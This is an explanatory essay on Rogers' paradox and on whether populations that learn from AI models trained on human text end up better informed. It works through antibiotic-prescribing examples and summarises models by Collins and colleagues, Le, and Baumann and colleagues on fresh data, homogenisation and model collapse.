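# When people learn from AI systems that learned from people: effects on what a society collectively knows

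## What a society knows, and how AI joins the way it learns

People find out a few things for themselves and learn most of the rest from parents, colleagues, books and, in recent years, AI systems. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that companies train on vast collections of text, mostly written by people, so that they can answer questions in ordinary language. People who use these models go on to write more text, which companies use to train later models. Knowledge therefore passes in a loop between people and models, along with mistakes, gaps and outdated advice. Researchers in economics, computer science and cultural evolution (the study of how beliefs and behaviour spread through populations) have built mathematical models of this loop to find out whether a population that learns this way ends up better informed than it would otherwise have been.

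### Finding out and being told

Individual learning means finding something out directly from the world, which takes time or effort, or carries risk. Social learning means taking a belief or behaviour from another person or an AI system. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, illustrated the difference with rats. A rat that samples every food it meets will widen its diet but will eventually eat poison, while a rat that eats only what its elders eat runs less risk but never learns to use a new food.

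Doctors choosing an antibiotic can face the same trade-off. Suppose the bacteria that cause a common infection become resistant to the drug in use every few years, and a different drug then works. A doctor can send a sample to a laboratory, which grows the bacteria and tests several drugs on them, but this takes days and money, and the patient may get worse in the meantime. The doctor can instead ask a colleague, which takes a minute, but the answer is only good if somebody did the laboratory work and the bacteria have not changed since.

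### One turn of the loop

Suppose a hospital doctor runs the test and finds that drug A no longer kills the bacteria while drug B does. She writes this up for a regional treatment guide. An AI company collects the guide along with millions of other pages and trains a model on them. A village doctor with a similar patient and no laboratory asks the model, gets the answer "drug B", and puts the same advice in a leaflet for local clinics. The company collects the leaflet in its turn. Drawn as a chain:

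the bacteria → a doctor who tests → her text → an AI model → a doctor who asks → his text → the next AI model

Two documents now recommend drug B, both based on a single test. The leaflet doesn't show that its author was repeating an answer. New information about the bacteria enters the chain only at the first arrow, when doctors test them. If the bacteria later become resistant to B, the advice becomes a stale copy, which accurately repeats an old finding but is no longer true. The guide and the leaflet will stay the same, and the next model will probably keep recommending B until enough doctors have tested again and recorded a different result.

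Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, put this loop into equations. People who learn for themselves write what they found, people who ask write what the model told them, and models also write some text directly, with no person in between. One generation in these equations is one model release. Let *h* be the share of people who find out for themselves and *s* the share of text that models write directly. The fraction of the next model's training text that counts as fresh data, meaning text by people who found out for themselves, is then

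*f* = (1 − *s*)*h*.

If 40% of doctors test and models write 30% of the text, *f* is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. Only 28% of the text the next model learns from reports a test, even though people wrote 70% of it, so the share written by people is a poor guide to how much of the text is fresh.

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, modeled a simpler version of the loop, without text. In their basic simulation, each of 1,000 people can learn alone, copy a randomly chosen person or ask an AI system. The AI system takes on the average state of the whole population at the end of every time step, so asking it amounts to copying everybody at once. They also simulate an AI system that learns from the world directly, which gives new information a second way to enter the population. The relevance of such simulations depends largely on whether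 people's habits respond to AI. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) describes learning in both directions, with human language already adapting to what models write.

### The collective world model and its equilibrium

Collins and colleagues define a world model as a "queryable understanding of the world", meaning one that can be used to answer questions. A doctor has such a model, at least of infections. Collins and colleagues leave open whether current language models have one. A *collective* world model is what a population as a whole believes about the world.

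The simulation measures what a society knows as the share of people who have the correct behaviour, and only one behaviour is correct at a time. For the doctors, this is the share who would prescribe the drug that currently works. At each step there is a 1% chance that the world changes, which makes everyone wrong until they learn the new behaviour. Collins and colleagues ran the simulation for 200,000 steps and averaged the share over the last 50,000 to find where the population settles.

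The population settles at an equilibrium, the long-run state in which every way of learning still in use yields the same benefit, so their shares stop changing. Suppose a correct prescription is worth 1, and a test always finds the right drug but takes effort that subtracts 0.3. A doctor who tests gets 0.7 regardless of what others do, but the benefit of asking the model depends on how many others test. While most doctors test, the model's answers rest on recent results and may be right 85% of the time, so asking yields 0.85 on average and more doctors start to ask. Fewer test results then reach the training text, the answers become outdated, and their accuracy falls. When accuracy reaches 70%, asking and testing yield the same benefit and no doctor has a reason to switch. Rogers' paradox is the result that easy copying can spread in this way without raising the average benefit above that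 of a population that never copies.

In Rogers' model, natural selection moves the population between the two habits over generations, while in Le's, people switch when they notice what works better. In both models, equilibrium fixes the balance between ways of learning, but beliefs keep changing. In *Model 18*, an online tutorial that rebuilds Rogers' model as a computer simulation, copiers make up about 80% of the population in the long run. Their share keeps fluctuating because each change in the world makes every copied belief wrong at once and gives those who learn alone a temporary advantage. A real population may also not be near its equilibrium. Le's model advances one step with each AI model release, and by that measure the loop between people and chatbots is still at an early stage.

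### Four measures that come apart

The share of people who are right is the most natural measure of what a society knows, and the simplest models include little else. Three other quantities also matter, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

Variety is the number of different beliefs in circulation and how evenly people divide among them. One measure is Hill-Shannon diversity, which *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) borrows from ecology. It gives the "effective number" of equally common beliefs, and equals *e* raised to the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the beliefs, where *p* is the share of people who hold each one. If doctors split evenly between two drugs, the result is 2. If 90% favour one, it is about 1.4.

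A group with more variety can be less accurate. Suppose drug B works, and two districts have 100 doctors each. In one, 95 doctors prescribe B and 5 prescribe A. In the other, 10 prescribe B, 25 prescribe A, 25 prescribe C, 20 prescribe D and 20 prescribe E. Then the bacteria change, and D becomes the only drug that works.

| District | Right while B works | Effective number of beliefs | Right once only D works |
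|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 95% | 1.2 | 0% |
| Varied | 10% | 4.8 | 20% |

Any patient would choose the uniform district before the change. Afterward, nobody there has the right answer for others to copy, so someone has to go back to the laboratory to find it. The varied district has 20 doctors who are right by luck and whom others can copy, though its patients got much worse care before the change.

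Homogenisation is a fall in the variety of beliefs or expressions across a population, whether or not the average becomes less accurate. The word usually implies criticism, though *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that uniform output is not in itself a fault. Developers adjust their models to give more accurate and less toxic answers, and both adjustments can shrink the range of likely outputs. The paper's concern is that the range of viewpoints people can still come across will narrow. A related concern is that people who rely on the same system make the same mistakes at the same time. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) traces this concern through earlier work under the names "algorithmic monoculture" and "outcome homogenisation". Doctors who err independently can correct one another, but if they all consult the same model, a second opinion is likely to repeat the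 first one's mistake.

People from varied backgrounds do not necessarily have varied knowledge. A hospital could recruit from ten countries and still have doctors who all learned from one textbook. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI, arguing that a wide range of groups in the data does not guarantee a wide range in the content of what a model knows. It is unsettled whether language models will narrow that content over time. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, thinks they could preserve today's norms and biases by reproducing them worldwide and so shaping the text that trains later models, but he also expects that they could recombine old ideas into new ones.

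Low variety can in turn reduce accuracy. Averaging many opinions gives good answers when people formed them independently, but worse ones once people have copied each other. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* explains that earlier models predicted nearly everyone would end up following the crowd, making opinions highly uniform and the crowd no more accurate than people who learn alone. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, therefore track success and diversity separately. They simulate research teams, such as those looking for a drug, that must get many interlocking choices right. In the simulations, an AI system that gives every team the same advice helps only under a narrow set of conditions. Otherwise, the teams converge too early on one approach and do worse in the long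 run.

Payoff is the value of what people learn minus the cost of learning it. In *Model 18*, a correct belief is worth 1, and individual learning costs 0.2 and succeeds half the time, so someone who learns alone gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average. A copier with no learning cost gains the same 0.3 by being right only 30% of the time. Their payoffs are equal, but their accuracy differs by 20 percentage points, which would matter a good deal to the patients. Some models do not fully separate payoff from accuracy. Collins and colleagues account for the cost of learning by lowering the chance of success from 66% to 62.7%, so their measure of the quality of the collective world model already includes a cost.

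The remaining measure is how quickly a population corrects its errors. A region where a tenth of the doctors are wrong each year, never the same ones, averages 90% accuracy over a decade. So does a region where all the doctors are right for nine years and wrong for the whole of the tenth because the bacteria changed and nobody noticed, though that last year is a disaster. A long-run average like the one Collins and colleagues use is the same for both histories, because it combines how well people do in quiet periods with how fast they recover after a change.

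### Whose knowledge the score counts

More seriously, a single score treats the population as if everyone faced the same conditions. Suppose 900 doctors work in a city where drug B is effective, and 100 work in a valley where only drug A works against the local bacteria. If all 1,000 prescribe B, the score is 90%. If every valley doctor prescribes A and 800 of the city doctors prescribe B, the score is also 90%. In the first case, every error is in the valley. An AI system that learned from the average would preserve this pattern, because it would recommend B to valley doctors who asked.

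Collins and colleagues call their own assumption of one collective world model that everybody shares highly simplistic. They expect a real one to represent some experiences and cultures far more than others, and note that an aggregate score hides these differences. Their simulated AI system learns from the mean of the whole population, whereas real ones learn from whatever data is easiest to get, which represents most of the world's people poorly. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) cites several studies in which the opinions that language models generate reflect only a small part of the world's. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) argues that homogenisation harms minoritised groups and then impoverishes everyone else too. The example of the doctors makes that plausible, because if drug B one day fails in the city, the city will need the valley's experience with drug A.

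The objection is weaker for questions with the same answer everywhere, such as the boiling point of a solvent, because the share of people who are right is then a fair summary. It is stronger where the right answer depends on place or circumstance, and strongest where people disagree about values. Scoring each group separately would help with answers that vary, but not with disagreements about values, because the models would have no established answer to score people against.

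### Why the models are so simple

Rogers called his own model "far too simple" to describe human culture realistically, but he only needed it to test a general claim. The claim was that if natural selection produced the capacity for culture, then culture must on average benefit those who have it. One counterexample is enough to refute this, even an imaginary species, provided its assumptions are consistent with how selection works. Rogers invented such a species and named it the snerdwump. Fazelpour and colleagues give a different reason for using abstract models. AI tools vary so much that a detailed model of one would reveal little about the next, while a general model can still show under which conditions a benefit becomes a harm.

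Neither reason is enough to support a forecast. Rogers noted that his snerdwumps do not prefer to copy the successful, improve on what they copy, or choose between copying and testing based on how good their information is. Doctors do all of these to some degree. Later researchers changed the assumptions and got different results, which *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* presents as a warning about oversimplified agents. Jansson adds that models that follow one belief at a time cannot produce tipping points or lock-in, because those arise from the way beliefs support one another. Le states that nobody has yet tested his equilibria with trained models or real users. Such models can show that a conclusion follows from their assumptions, but only observation can establish how many village doctors, if any, stop testing when they have a chatbot.

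## Rogers' paradox: why cheap copying may leave a population no better off

Copying saves a person the effort of finding things out, but somebody still has to make that effort, and the more people copy, the fewer are left to do so. In Rogers' model, this cancels the whole benefit, so a population that can copy does no better than one that can't. Laland (2004) wrote that biologists who study animal learning commonly assume that the saved effort makes the population better off, and called this assumption "inherently flawed".

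### The premises

The doctors who have to choose an antibiotic fit a simplified version of the model that Le uses. As before, prescribing the drug that works is worth 1, and any other drug is worth 0. The rest of the model consists of four premises:

1. The world changes. Between one generation of doctors and the next, the bacteria change with probability *u*, and the drug that used to work stops working.
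2. Learners pay and are right. They run the test at a cost *c* and always find the right drug, so they get 1 − *c* whatever anybody else does.
3. Copiers pay nothing. Each one copies a random member of the previous generation, who may have been a learner or another copier. The copy is right only if that person was right and the bacteria have not changed since.
4. Whatever pays more spreads. If copiers do better than learners, the next generation has more copiers in it, and the other way round.

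### Where the population settles

Let *h* be the share of doctors who learn, *a* the chance that a copier is right, and *q* the share of all doctors who are right. Every learner is right, so

*q* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*a*.

A copier needs to have picked somebody who was right, and needs the world to have stayed the same, so in the long run

*a* = (1 − *u*)*q*.

Take *u* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.3, and suppose that everyone tests at first. The first doctor to copy is right 95% of the time and gets 0.95, while the others get 0.70, so copying spreads. (It would never start if *u* were larger than *c*.) As it spreads, *a* falls until copying and learning pay the same, which means

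*a* = 1 − *c*.

Putting this into the second equation gives *q* = (1 − *c*)/(1 − *u*), and the first equation then gives

*h* = *u*(1 − *c*) / (*c*(1 − *u*)).

With the numbers above, *h* is 0.035/0.285, or about 0.12. So about 12% of doctors test, and they get 1 − 0.3 = 0.70. The other 88% copy, are right 70% of the time, and also get 0.70, which is what everybody got before copying existed.

The population does gain something before it reaches that point. The table shows the long-run results for each share of doctors who test, if that share stayed fixed.

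| Doctors who test | Copiers who are right | All doctors who are right | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% (the first copier) | 100% | 0.70 |
| 50% | 90% | 95% | 0.80 |
| 38% | 88% | 92% | 0.81 |
| 25% | 83% | 87% | 0.79 |
| 12% | 70% | 74% | 0.70 |
| 5% | 49% | 51% | 0.50 |

Somebody running the health service would want to stop at 38%, where the average payoff is highest. But at that point a copier gets 0.88 and a tester still gets 0.70, so doctors keep switching to copying until the gain is gone. Economists would recognise this as free-riding, because the tester bears the full burden of a test while everyone shares the benefit. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a review, describes economic models with the same outcome, where people who can watch each other's experiments run too few of their own. In *Does Social/Cultural Learning Increase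 Human Adaptability?*, Kameda and Nakanishi call this the "producer-scrounger dilemma", a term from the study of animals that feed in groups.

### The same payoff with less knowledge

The average payoff returns to 0.70, but only about 74% of doctors are right at equilibrium, compared with all of them when everyone tested. The payoff is the same because the doctors also put less effort into testing, which exactly offsets the loss in accuracy. When everyone tested, the average benefit was 1.00 and the effort of testing took away 0.30. At equilibrium the average benefit is 0.737, and the average effort is 0.037 because only 12% of doctors test.

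In Rogers' model the trade is fair, because whoever saves effort by copying also bears the loss if the copied answer is wrong. When a real doctor copies, the patient bears most of that loss and gets none of the saving. "No better off" is therefore too mild a description wherever some people save the effort and others suffer from the mistakes.

The fall is smaller in Rogers' original model, which has only two possible environments and two behaviours. A disturbance is equally likely to leave the environment in either state, so an out-of-date copy is right half the time by luck. Rogers measured accuracy by the correlation *r* between behaviour and environment, which is 1 when everybody behaves appropriately and 0 when they do no better than chance. If copying is free, *r* = (1 − *c*)/(1 − *u*), the same expression as for *q* above. In the example *r* is 0.74, so the share of individuals who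 are right, (1 + *r*)/2, is about 87%, compared with 74% in the simplified version, where an outdated answer is always wrong.

The paradox has a different implication for knowledge in the simulation by Collins and colleagues, which includes the cost of learning in the chance of success. When copiers and learners do equally well there, they are also equally accurate, so the share of people who are right stays at its baseline of 0.58 with or without copying. This fits cases where the drawback of learning is the risk of getting it wrong. But a laboratory test takes time and money and usually gives the right answer. A lot of human fact-finding seems closer to that, so I expect copying to lower accuracy in most practical cases.

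Rogers' formula also implies, oddly, that a population should be more accurate about things that change faster. If the chance of change rose from 5% to 20%, copying would be riskier, 58% of doctors would test, and 88% would be right. Rogers suggested that this may explain why a model without culture had predicted the diet of the Aché, foragers in Paraguay, so well. The supply of different foods may shift too quickly for tradition to be much use. Hunting techniques are hard to work out alone and go out of date slowly, so he expected more copying there and that such a model's predictions would fit less well. He calculated that for 90% of a population to copy while *r* stays at 0.9, the environment could change only about once in 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

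### Which premises matter

Rogers also made the argument with a graph of payoff against the share of copiers. The learners' payoff is a flat line, because it doesn't depend on what others do. The copiers' payoff starts above that line and falls steadily to below it, so the two must cross, whatever the curve's exact shape. At the crossing, everybody gets the learners' payoff. Changing whom people copy can change the shape of the copiers' curve, but it doesn't change the learners' payoff.

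Several later models reached the same result. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* added age groups to the population and found that copying still did not raise the average. Kameda and Nakanishi note that the result holds even if copiers consult several people and follow the majority, as long as learners still ignore everyone. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* found the paradox again in a game with changing rewards, when each player either always searches or always copies. The structure of the problem may matter more than that of the population. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* lists structured reward environments among the changes researchers made in response to the paradox.

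The paradox requires a changing world. When the tutorial *Model 18* sets the chance of change to zero, copiers take over almost completely and the average payoff rises well above the learners'. Kameda and Nakanishi give the example of a poisonous mushroom. If it killed somebody in the tribe centuries ago, that is still worth knowing, and nobody needs to repeat the test. But even very rare change brings the paradox back. With *u* = 0.001, the formula predicts that only about 0.2% of people learn. With so few learners, the right answer takes hundreds of generations to spread again after each change, and the long-run average returns to 0.70.

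Le showed that the strict result also requires everyone to face the same cost of testing. Suppose instead that costs range evenly from 0 to 0.6, so that the average is still 0.3. People with low costs keep testing, and the others copy. In Le's version, they copy by asking an AI model trained on what everyone writes, and the answers they get are right about 84% of the time. The average payoff rises from 0.70 to about 0.86. The gains go to people whose costs were high, such as a doctor a day's drive from the nearest laboratory, while those who still test are no better off than before. Real costs differ a lot, so this seriously limits the claim that copying benefits nobody. The population does become less accurate, though, with about 12% of people wrong, compared with none when everyone tested.

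### When copying makes learning better

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson examined the paradox in their 1995 paper *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* According to Kameda and Nakanishi's summary, Boyd and Richerson concluded that Rogers was right as long as copying only spares copiers the effort of learning for themselves. To raise the average, copying has to raise the flat line in Rogers' graph by making learning itself easier or more accurate.

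One way is for the same person to do both. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, modeled a skill worth *D* that a person working alone acquires with probability *δ* at a cost *C*<sub>I</sub>. Social learners in this model watch several members of the previous generation. If any of them has the skill, the social learner picks it up at a cost *C*<sub>S</sub>, and otherwise tries alone. Whenever copying works, it brings an advantage of

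*D*(1 − *δ*) + *C*<sub>I</sub> − *C*<sub>S</sub>.

The difference between the two costs is the saving that Rogers had already counted. The new term, *D*(1 − *δ*), reflects social learners' better chance of acquiring the skill. If people working alone succeed only one time in ten, this term equals 0.9*D*, which can be far more than any saving in effort. Boyd and Richerson reduce the total advantage to account for the chance that nobody nearby has the skill or that the world has changed. If what remains exceeds the fixed cost of being able to copy, social learners do better than individual learners whatever the mix of the two, and the population gains.

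Copying can also let knowledge build up. Boyd and Richerson imagine early humans who discover how to strike useful flakes from stones. If each person has to discover this afresh, any improvement is lost when its inventor dies. But if people can learn by watching, the next person starts from the improved flake and may improve it again, until the group has techniques that none of its members could have invented alone. *Culture*, Boyd's essay for a general audience, describes Sir John Franklin's expedition, which set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the expedition for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Central Inuit have raised children for at least 700 years.

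Rogers' model does not cover a case like this, because in it individual learners can find out everything that copiers know, and copied information only loses value. A population of people who each learn alone is a useless baseline for Arctic survival but a reasonable one for the antibiotic, since any doctor with a laboratory can run the test. The paradox therefore applies best to facts that one person can check and that keep changing, and much less to skills that took generations to develop.

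### A tournament of strategies

In Rogers' model, copiers choose whom to copy at random. In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2010) tested how well copying would do with better rules, offering a first prize of €10,000 for the best one. They received 104 entries. Each entry was a set of rules for how simulated agents should behave in a world with 100 possible behaviours, a few of which had very high payoffs. Any payoff could change from one round to the next.

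In each round, an agent could innovate, observe or exploit. Innovating gave it a new behaviour and that behaviour's exact payoff. Observing let it copy a behaviour that another agent was performing, with some risk of error. Exploiting meant performing a behaviour it already knew, and only this move earned anything. Every move took one round, so copying was no faster than innovating. Each agent had about a 1 in 50 chance of dying in each round, and agents with higher average earnings were more likely to leave offspring that used the same strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population in the last 2,500 of 10,000 rounds. The entries first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed together.

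The winner, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing and gave less weight to older information. In the first stage, Rendell and colleagues found that strategies scored higher the more of their learning was copying, and lower if they spent many rounds on learning of any kind. Successful strategies also timed their learning well, doing more of it when payoffs dropped, a sign that the world had changed.

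Copying did well because agents usually performed the best behaviour they knew. Agents who copied therefore saw mostly good behaviours, while those who innovated got random ones. Doctors probably benefit from copying in the same way. A colleague who has tried three drugs will mostly prescribe the one that worked best, so a doctor who copies her avoids trying the other two. This benefit would be much smaller if she never saw her patients again to find out how they did.

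This explains why copying can spread even when it saves no effort. It is weaker evidence that copying makes a population better off, because the score measured how well a strategy did against its rivals, and Rogers' copiers also beat the learners as long as there are enough learners to copy.

### Tests with people

Kameda and Nakanishi tested the paradox with 300 students at Hokkaido University in Japan. In each of 60 rounds, the students guessed which of two nests a rabbit was in, earning 30 yen for each correct guess. The rabbit moved in 20% of the rounds. A "search machine" gave a noisy clue that, used alone, led to the right answer 67% of the time. It was free for some students and cost others 15 yen per use. Some students played alone, while others played in groups of six and could see what three other members had guessed in the previous round.

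When searching cost money, fewer students paid for it in groups than alone, and the gap widened as the game went on. This is the free-riding that Rogers' model predicts. Overall, though, students in groups earned more than those who played alone and were about equally accurate. In Rogers' model, copying leaves earnings unchanged and lowers accuracy, so the groups did better than predicted on both counts.

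Kameda and Nakanishi attribute this result to people being more flexible than Rogers' learners, who ignore others completely. A student who has paid for an unclear clue can still look at what the others chose. When they simulated agents like this over 100,000 generations, the population that could copy had a higher average payoff than the one that couldn't, across the range of conditions they tried. In one case, fewer than 5% of the population that could copy still searched, compared with everyone in the population that couldn't.

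The experiment alone isn't conclusive, because 60 rounds may be too few to reach an equilibrium. In Rogers' model, the average payoff rises at first and falls back only once copying is very common, so a short game could end before the payoff falls. The simulations ran long enough to rule this out, but they assume the flexibility that the experiment was meant to reveal.

Other experiments suggest that people may copy much less than they would at Rogers' equilibrium. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several research groups found people copying less than would have earned them the most. In an online quiz described in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, 68 of 225 participants never copied anyone, and only 19 copied on more than half of the 100 questions. The review of exploration found mixed evidence on whether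 people explore less when they can watch others. If people do copy less than is best for them individually, each loses a little, but the group may gain. In the worked example, doctors would average about 0.80 if half of them kept testing, compared with 0.70 if they all did whatever was best for them individually.

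## Three answers to whether an AI trained on everyone makes everyone better off

Rogers' copiers each picked one person to imitate, whereas someone who asks a language model draws on the writing of millions of people with little effort. Three recent models differ on whether this improves the outcome. Collins and colleagues find that a population with such an AI ends up knowing as much as one without it. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, find that people end up worse off at tasks such as journalism and scientific research. Le's model shows no long-run benefit when finding things out is equally hard for everyone, but a large average gain when it is harder for some people than for others.

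Much of the disagreement comes from what each model assumes about people who still find things out for themselves. In Rogers' model, their payoff stays the same however many others copy, and everybody ends up with that payoff in the long run. An AI can change the long-run average if it raises or lowers that payoff, or if the payoff differs between people to begin with.

### An AI that matches the average

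The simulation by Collins and colleagues follows 1,000 people in a changing world. At each step, people whose behaviour is right for the current state of the world survive with probability 0.93, and everyone else with probability 0.85. Newcomers replace the dead, and each inherits a way of learning from the survivors, with a 0.5% chance of switching to another. A way of learning that more often leads to the right behaviour therefore spreads, but slowly, because the wrong behaviour only slightly lowers the chance of survival.

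Learning alone succeeds 62.7% of the time after a penalty is subtracted, while copying another person and asking the AI carry no penalty. The rule that the AI matches the population's average matters more than any of these numbers. If 58% of people are right, the AI is right 58% of the time, the same as a person picked at random, even though it draws on everyone's answers.

In the long run the AI made no difference to how many people were right, which was about 58%, the same as when nobody could copy at all. Collins and colleagues then made copying from other people harder or less reliable, which made the AI more attractive by comparison, but the level still didn't change. As in Rogers' model, people took up the easier way of learning until it had no advantage left.

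Collins and colleagues published the study in a Royal Society journal in 2026, a year after the preprint. One formula in the preprint does not fit the simulations. It multiplies the 62.7% who learn successfully by the 93% of them who survive to get 58.3%, apparently counting newcomers as wrong until they have had a chance to learn. Copying from such a population would succeed at most 57.7% of the time, less often than learning alone, so copying would never spread. The formula seems to leave out that deaths remove more of the people who are wrong. About 64.8% of the survivors are right, so copying one of them works 64.1% of the time, slightly more often than learning alone. The study's finding comes from the simulation, which tracks each person and in which learners and copiers did coexist.

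An AI with access to everybody's answers could do much better than a random stranger. If 627 people out of 1,000 have the right behaviour, that behaviour is also the most common, so an AI that always gave the most common answer would be right every time until the world changed. Le tried this in a model with equations simple enough to solve by hand.

### Why a better AI does not stay better

Le's model covers many separate facts and keeps the premises of the antibiotic example, except that people ask an AI instead of a colleague. Learners still pay *c* and are always right, and *u* is now the chance that a fact changes between one AI release and the next. The AI states a fact correctly as often as its training text does. If *a* is the AI's accuracy when people ask, *f* is the share of fresh data in the text, and copying is faithful, the accuracy of the next release is

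*a*<sub>next</sub> = (1 − *u*)[*f* + (1 − *f*)*a*].

Fresh text is correct when people write it, and copied text is correct as often as the last AI was. For the new AI to be right, the fact must also stay the same until somebody asks. In the long run, asking the AI and learning the fact again are equally worthwhile, so the AI's accuracy is *a* = 1 − *c*. The fresh share of the text, *f*, has the same formula as the share of doctors who test when the rest copy a random colleague. With *u* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.3, *f* is again 12%, and the AI is right 70% of the time. An AI trained on every doctor's text therefore helps doctors no more in the long run than copying a random colleague did.

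The AI is less accurate when tests cost more. It is right 90% of the time if a test costs 0.1, but only 40% of the time if a test costs 0.6. People therefore get the worst answers about things that are hard to find out, which are presumably the things they most want to ask about. Le points out that neither the AI's design nor the amount of training data changes this. If the AI improves, more people stop testing, and its training text gets worse until accuracy is back at 1 − *c*. Suppose a test costs 0.3, and developers built an AI that could tell a laboratory report from a leaflet repeating it and gave the report more weight. Fewer tests would then be enough to reach 70% accuracy, so more doctors would stop testing, and accuracy would still settle at 70%.

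Text that AI systems write directly makes more work for people, because it takes up room in the training data without adding any tests. If AI systems write a share *s* of the text, the share of people who must find out for themselves is

*h* = *f* / (1 − *s*).

The table uses the same costs and rate of change as before.

| Text that AI systems write | People who find out | People who are right | Average effort | Average payoff |
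|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 74% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 30% | 18% | 75% | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 31% | 79% | 0.09 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 61% | 88% | 0.18 | 0.70 |

As AI output fills the training data, the population becomes better informed. The AI becomes less reliable, so more people go back to testing, and those who test are always right. The extra effort cancels the whole benefit, so the average payoff doesn't change. Above about 88% AI text, the AI would be less useful than a test even if everybody tested, so there is no reason to ask it.

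The table also assumes that fresh text covers every fact. In Le's simulation, 4,000 people each write about one of 4,000 facts, chosen at random. About 37% of the facts get no human text between two releases, and the AI keeps its old answers for those. As a result, with no AI-written text, 19% of people have to learn, instead of 12%. Real coverage is probably more uneven, because people write a lot about a few subjects and very little about most others.

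An AI that gives the majority answer needs even more fresh text. In this version, each release learns from nine statements about every fact, and a change in the world makes all nine wrong. An AI that repeats a random statement may be right again as soon as one doctor has reported the new result, but an AI that gives the majority answer needs five such reports. If 12% of statements are fresh, at least five of the nine are fresh in only about one release in 430, compared with about one in eight if 32% are fresh. Le found that the population settles at a fresh share of 0.32, compared with 0.12 for the AI that repeats statements in proportion. Accuracy and average payoff are both 0.70 again. If AI systems also write 30% of the text, about 46% of people have to find things out for themselves, compared with 18% for the AI that repeats statements in proportion.

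This test puts majority answers at a disadvantage because Le's learners never make mistakes, so the majority has nothing to correct. In the simulation by Collins and colleagues, more than a third of the learners get it wrong, so the most common answer would be far better than the average one for as long as the world stayed the same. I expect this would produce a bigger temporary gain, followed by a bigger move away from learning.

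Both models also depend on people noticing how reliable the AI is, since payoffs only level out if askers who do badly go back to learning. Collins and colleagues cite evidence that people may believe an AI's output is correct when it isn't. If doctors overestimate the AI's accuracy by ten percentage points, they will keep switching to it until its true accuracy is 60%. By then only 8% of them test, and the average payoff is about 0.61 instead of 0.70. The "no better off" result therefore assumes that people judge the AI correctly, and they do worse if they trust it too much.

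### When a partner bears part of the loss

In the cases so far, the person who asks the AI bears the whole loss if the answer is wrong. In a lot of work, other people share that loss. If one author of a joint report hands in a careless chapter, for example, the other author suffers too. Baumann and colleagues built their model around this situation, which they call the "collaboration game".

In the game, people meet in random pairs to produce something together. Each person can do their part, leave it to an AI, or do nothing. Human work adds *b*/2 to each person's payoff and takes *c*<sub>h</sub> from the worker's. AI work adds *a*/2 to each person's payoff and takes a smaller amount, *c*<sub>a</sub>, from the payoff of the person who used the AI. Here *a* now stands for the quality of AI work, in the same units as *b*. Doing nothing changes neither payoff. People imitate those with higher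 payoffs.

The model also assumes that AI quality falls as more people use AI, because of model collapse, a generative model's decline in accuracy or variety when developers train it repeatedly on the output of earlier models. If a share *x* of people use AI, its quality is

*a* = *b* − *mx*,

where *m* measures how severe the collapse is.

One of their examples has *b* = 4.5, a human cost of 2, an AI cost of 1.5 and *m* = 2. Doing the work adds 2.25 to a person's own payoff and costs 2, so without AI everybody works and gets 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The first person to use AI saves 0.5 in effort and loses almost nothing in quality, so others follow until half the population uses AI. AI quality is then 3.5, so AI work adds 1.75 to the user's own payoff, 0.5 less than human work would. This loss cancels the saving in effort, so nobody gains by switching either way.

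But the user's partner also gets 0.5 less, with no saving to make up for it. Half the population imposes this loss on a partner, so the average payoff falls by 0.25, from 2.5 to 2.25. People who still do their own work also get 2.25, because half their partners hand in AI work. The once-flat line in Rogers' graph now slopes downward.

Baumann and colleagues call the general result Theorem 1. It applies if people would do the task without AI, and if AI quality falls far enough that some of them go on doing it themselves. The average payoff then changes by

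−*x*(*c*<sub>h</sub> − *c*<sub>a</sub>),

which is the share of people who use AI multiplied by the effort each of them saves. This is always a loss. The decline in quality doesn't have to follow a straight line for the proof to work, as long as quality is still falling at the point where human and AI work pay the same.

This is a loss because people share the value of their work. If each person kept all of it, AI use in the example would stop at a quarter of the population, AI quality would be 4.0, and everybody would get 2.5, the same as without AI, which is Rogers' paradox again. A newspaper article or a treatment guide benefits many more people than one partner, so the loss there could be larger than in the theorem, provided the author still had enough reason to write it.

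The average payoff is highest, at about 2.53, when one person in eight uses AI, but people keep switching to it until half do. The average therefore rises after the AI arrives and later falls, as in Le's simulation, so early benefits are poor evidence of where the population will end up.

### Which tasks lose

Theorem 1 covers only some kinds of tasks. Baumann and colleagues sort tasks by whether people would do them without AI, and by whether collapse is weak or strong. Their formulas give the payoffs below, with *b* = 3.5 for tasks people would not do without AI and *b* = 4.5 for tasks they would, and *m* = 0.4 for weak collapse and *m* = 2 for strong collapse.

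| Done without AI? | Collapse | Their examples | Long run with AI | Average payoff, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Weak | Transcripts, routine summaries | Everyone uses AI | 0 and 1.60 |
| No | Strong | Code documentation, personal websites | A quarter use AI, the rest do nothing | 0 and 0.38 |
| Yes | Weak | Medical diagnosis | Everyone uses AI | 2.50 and 2.60 |
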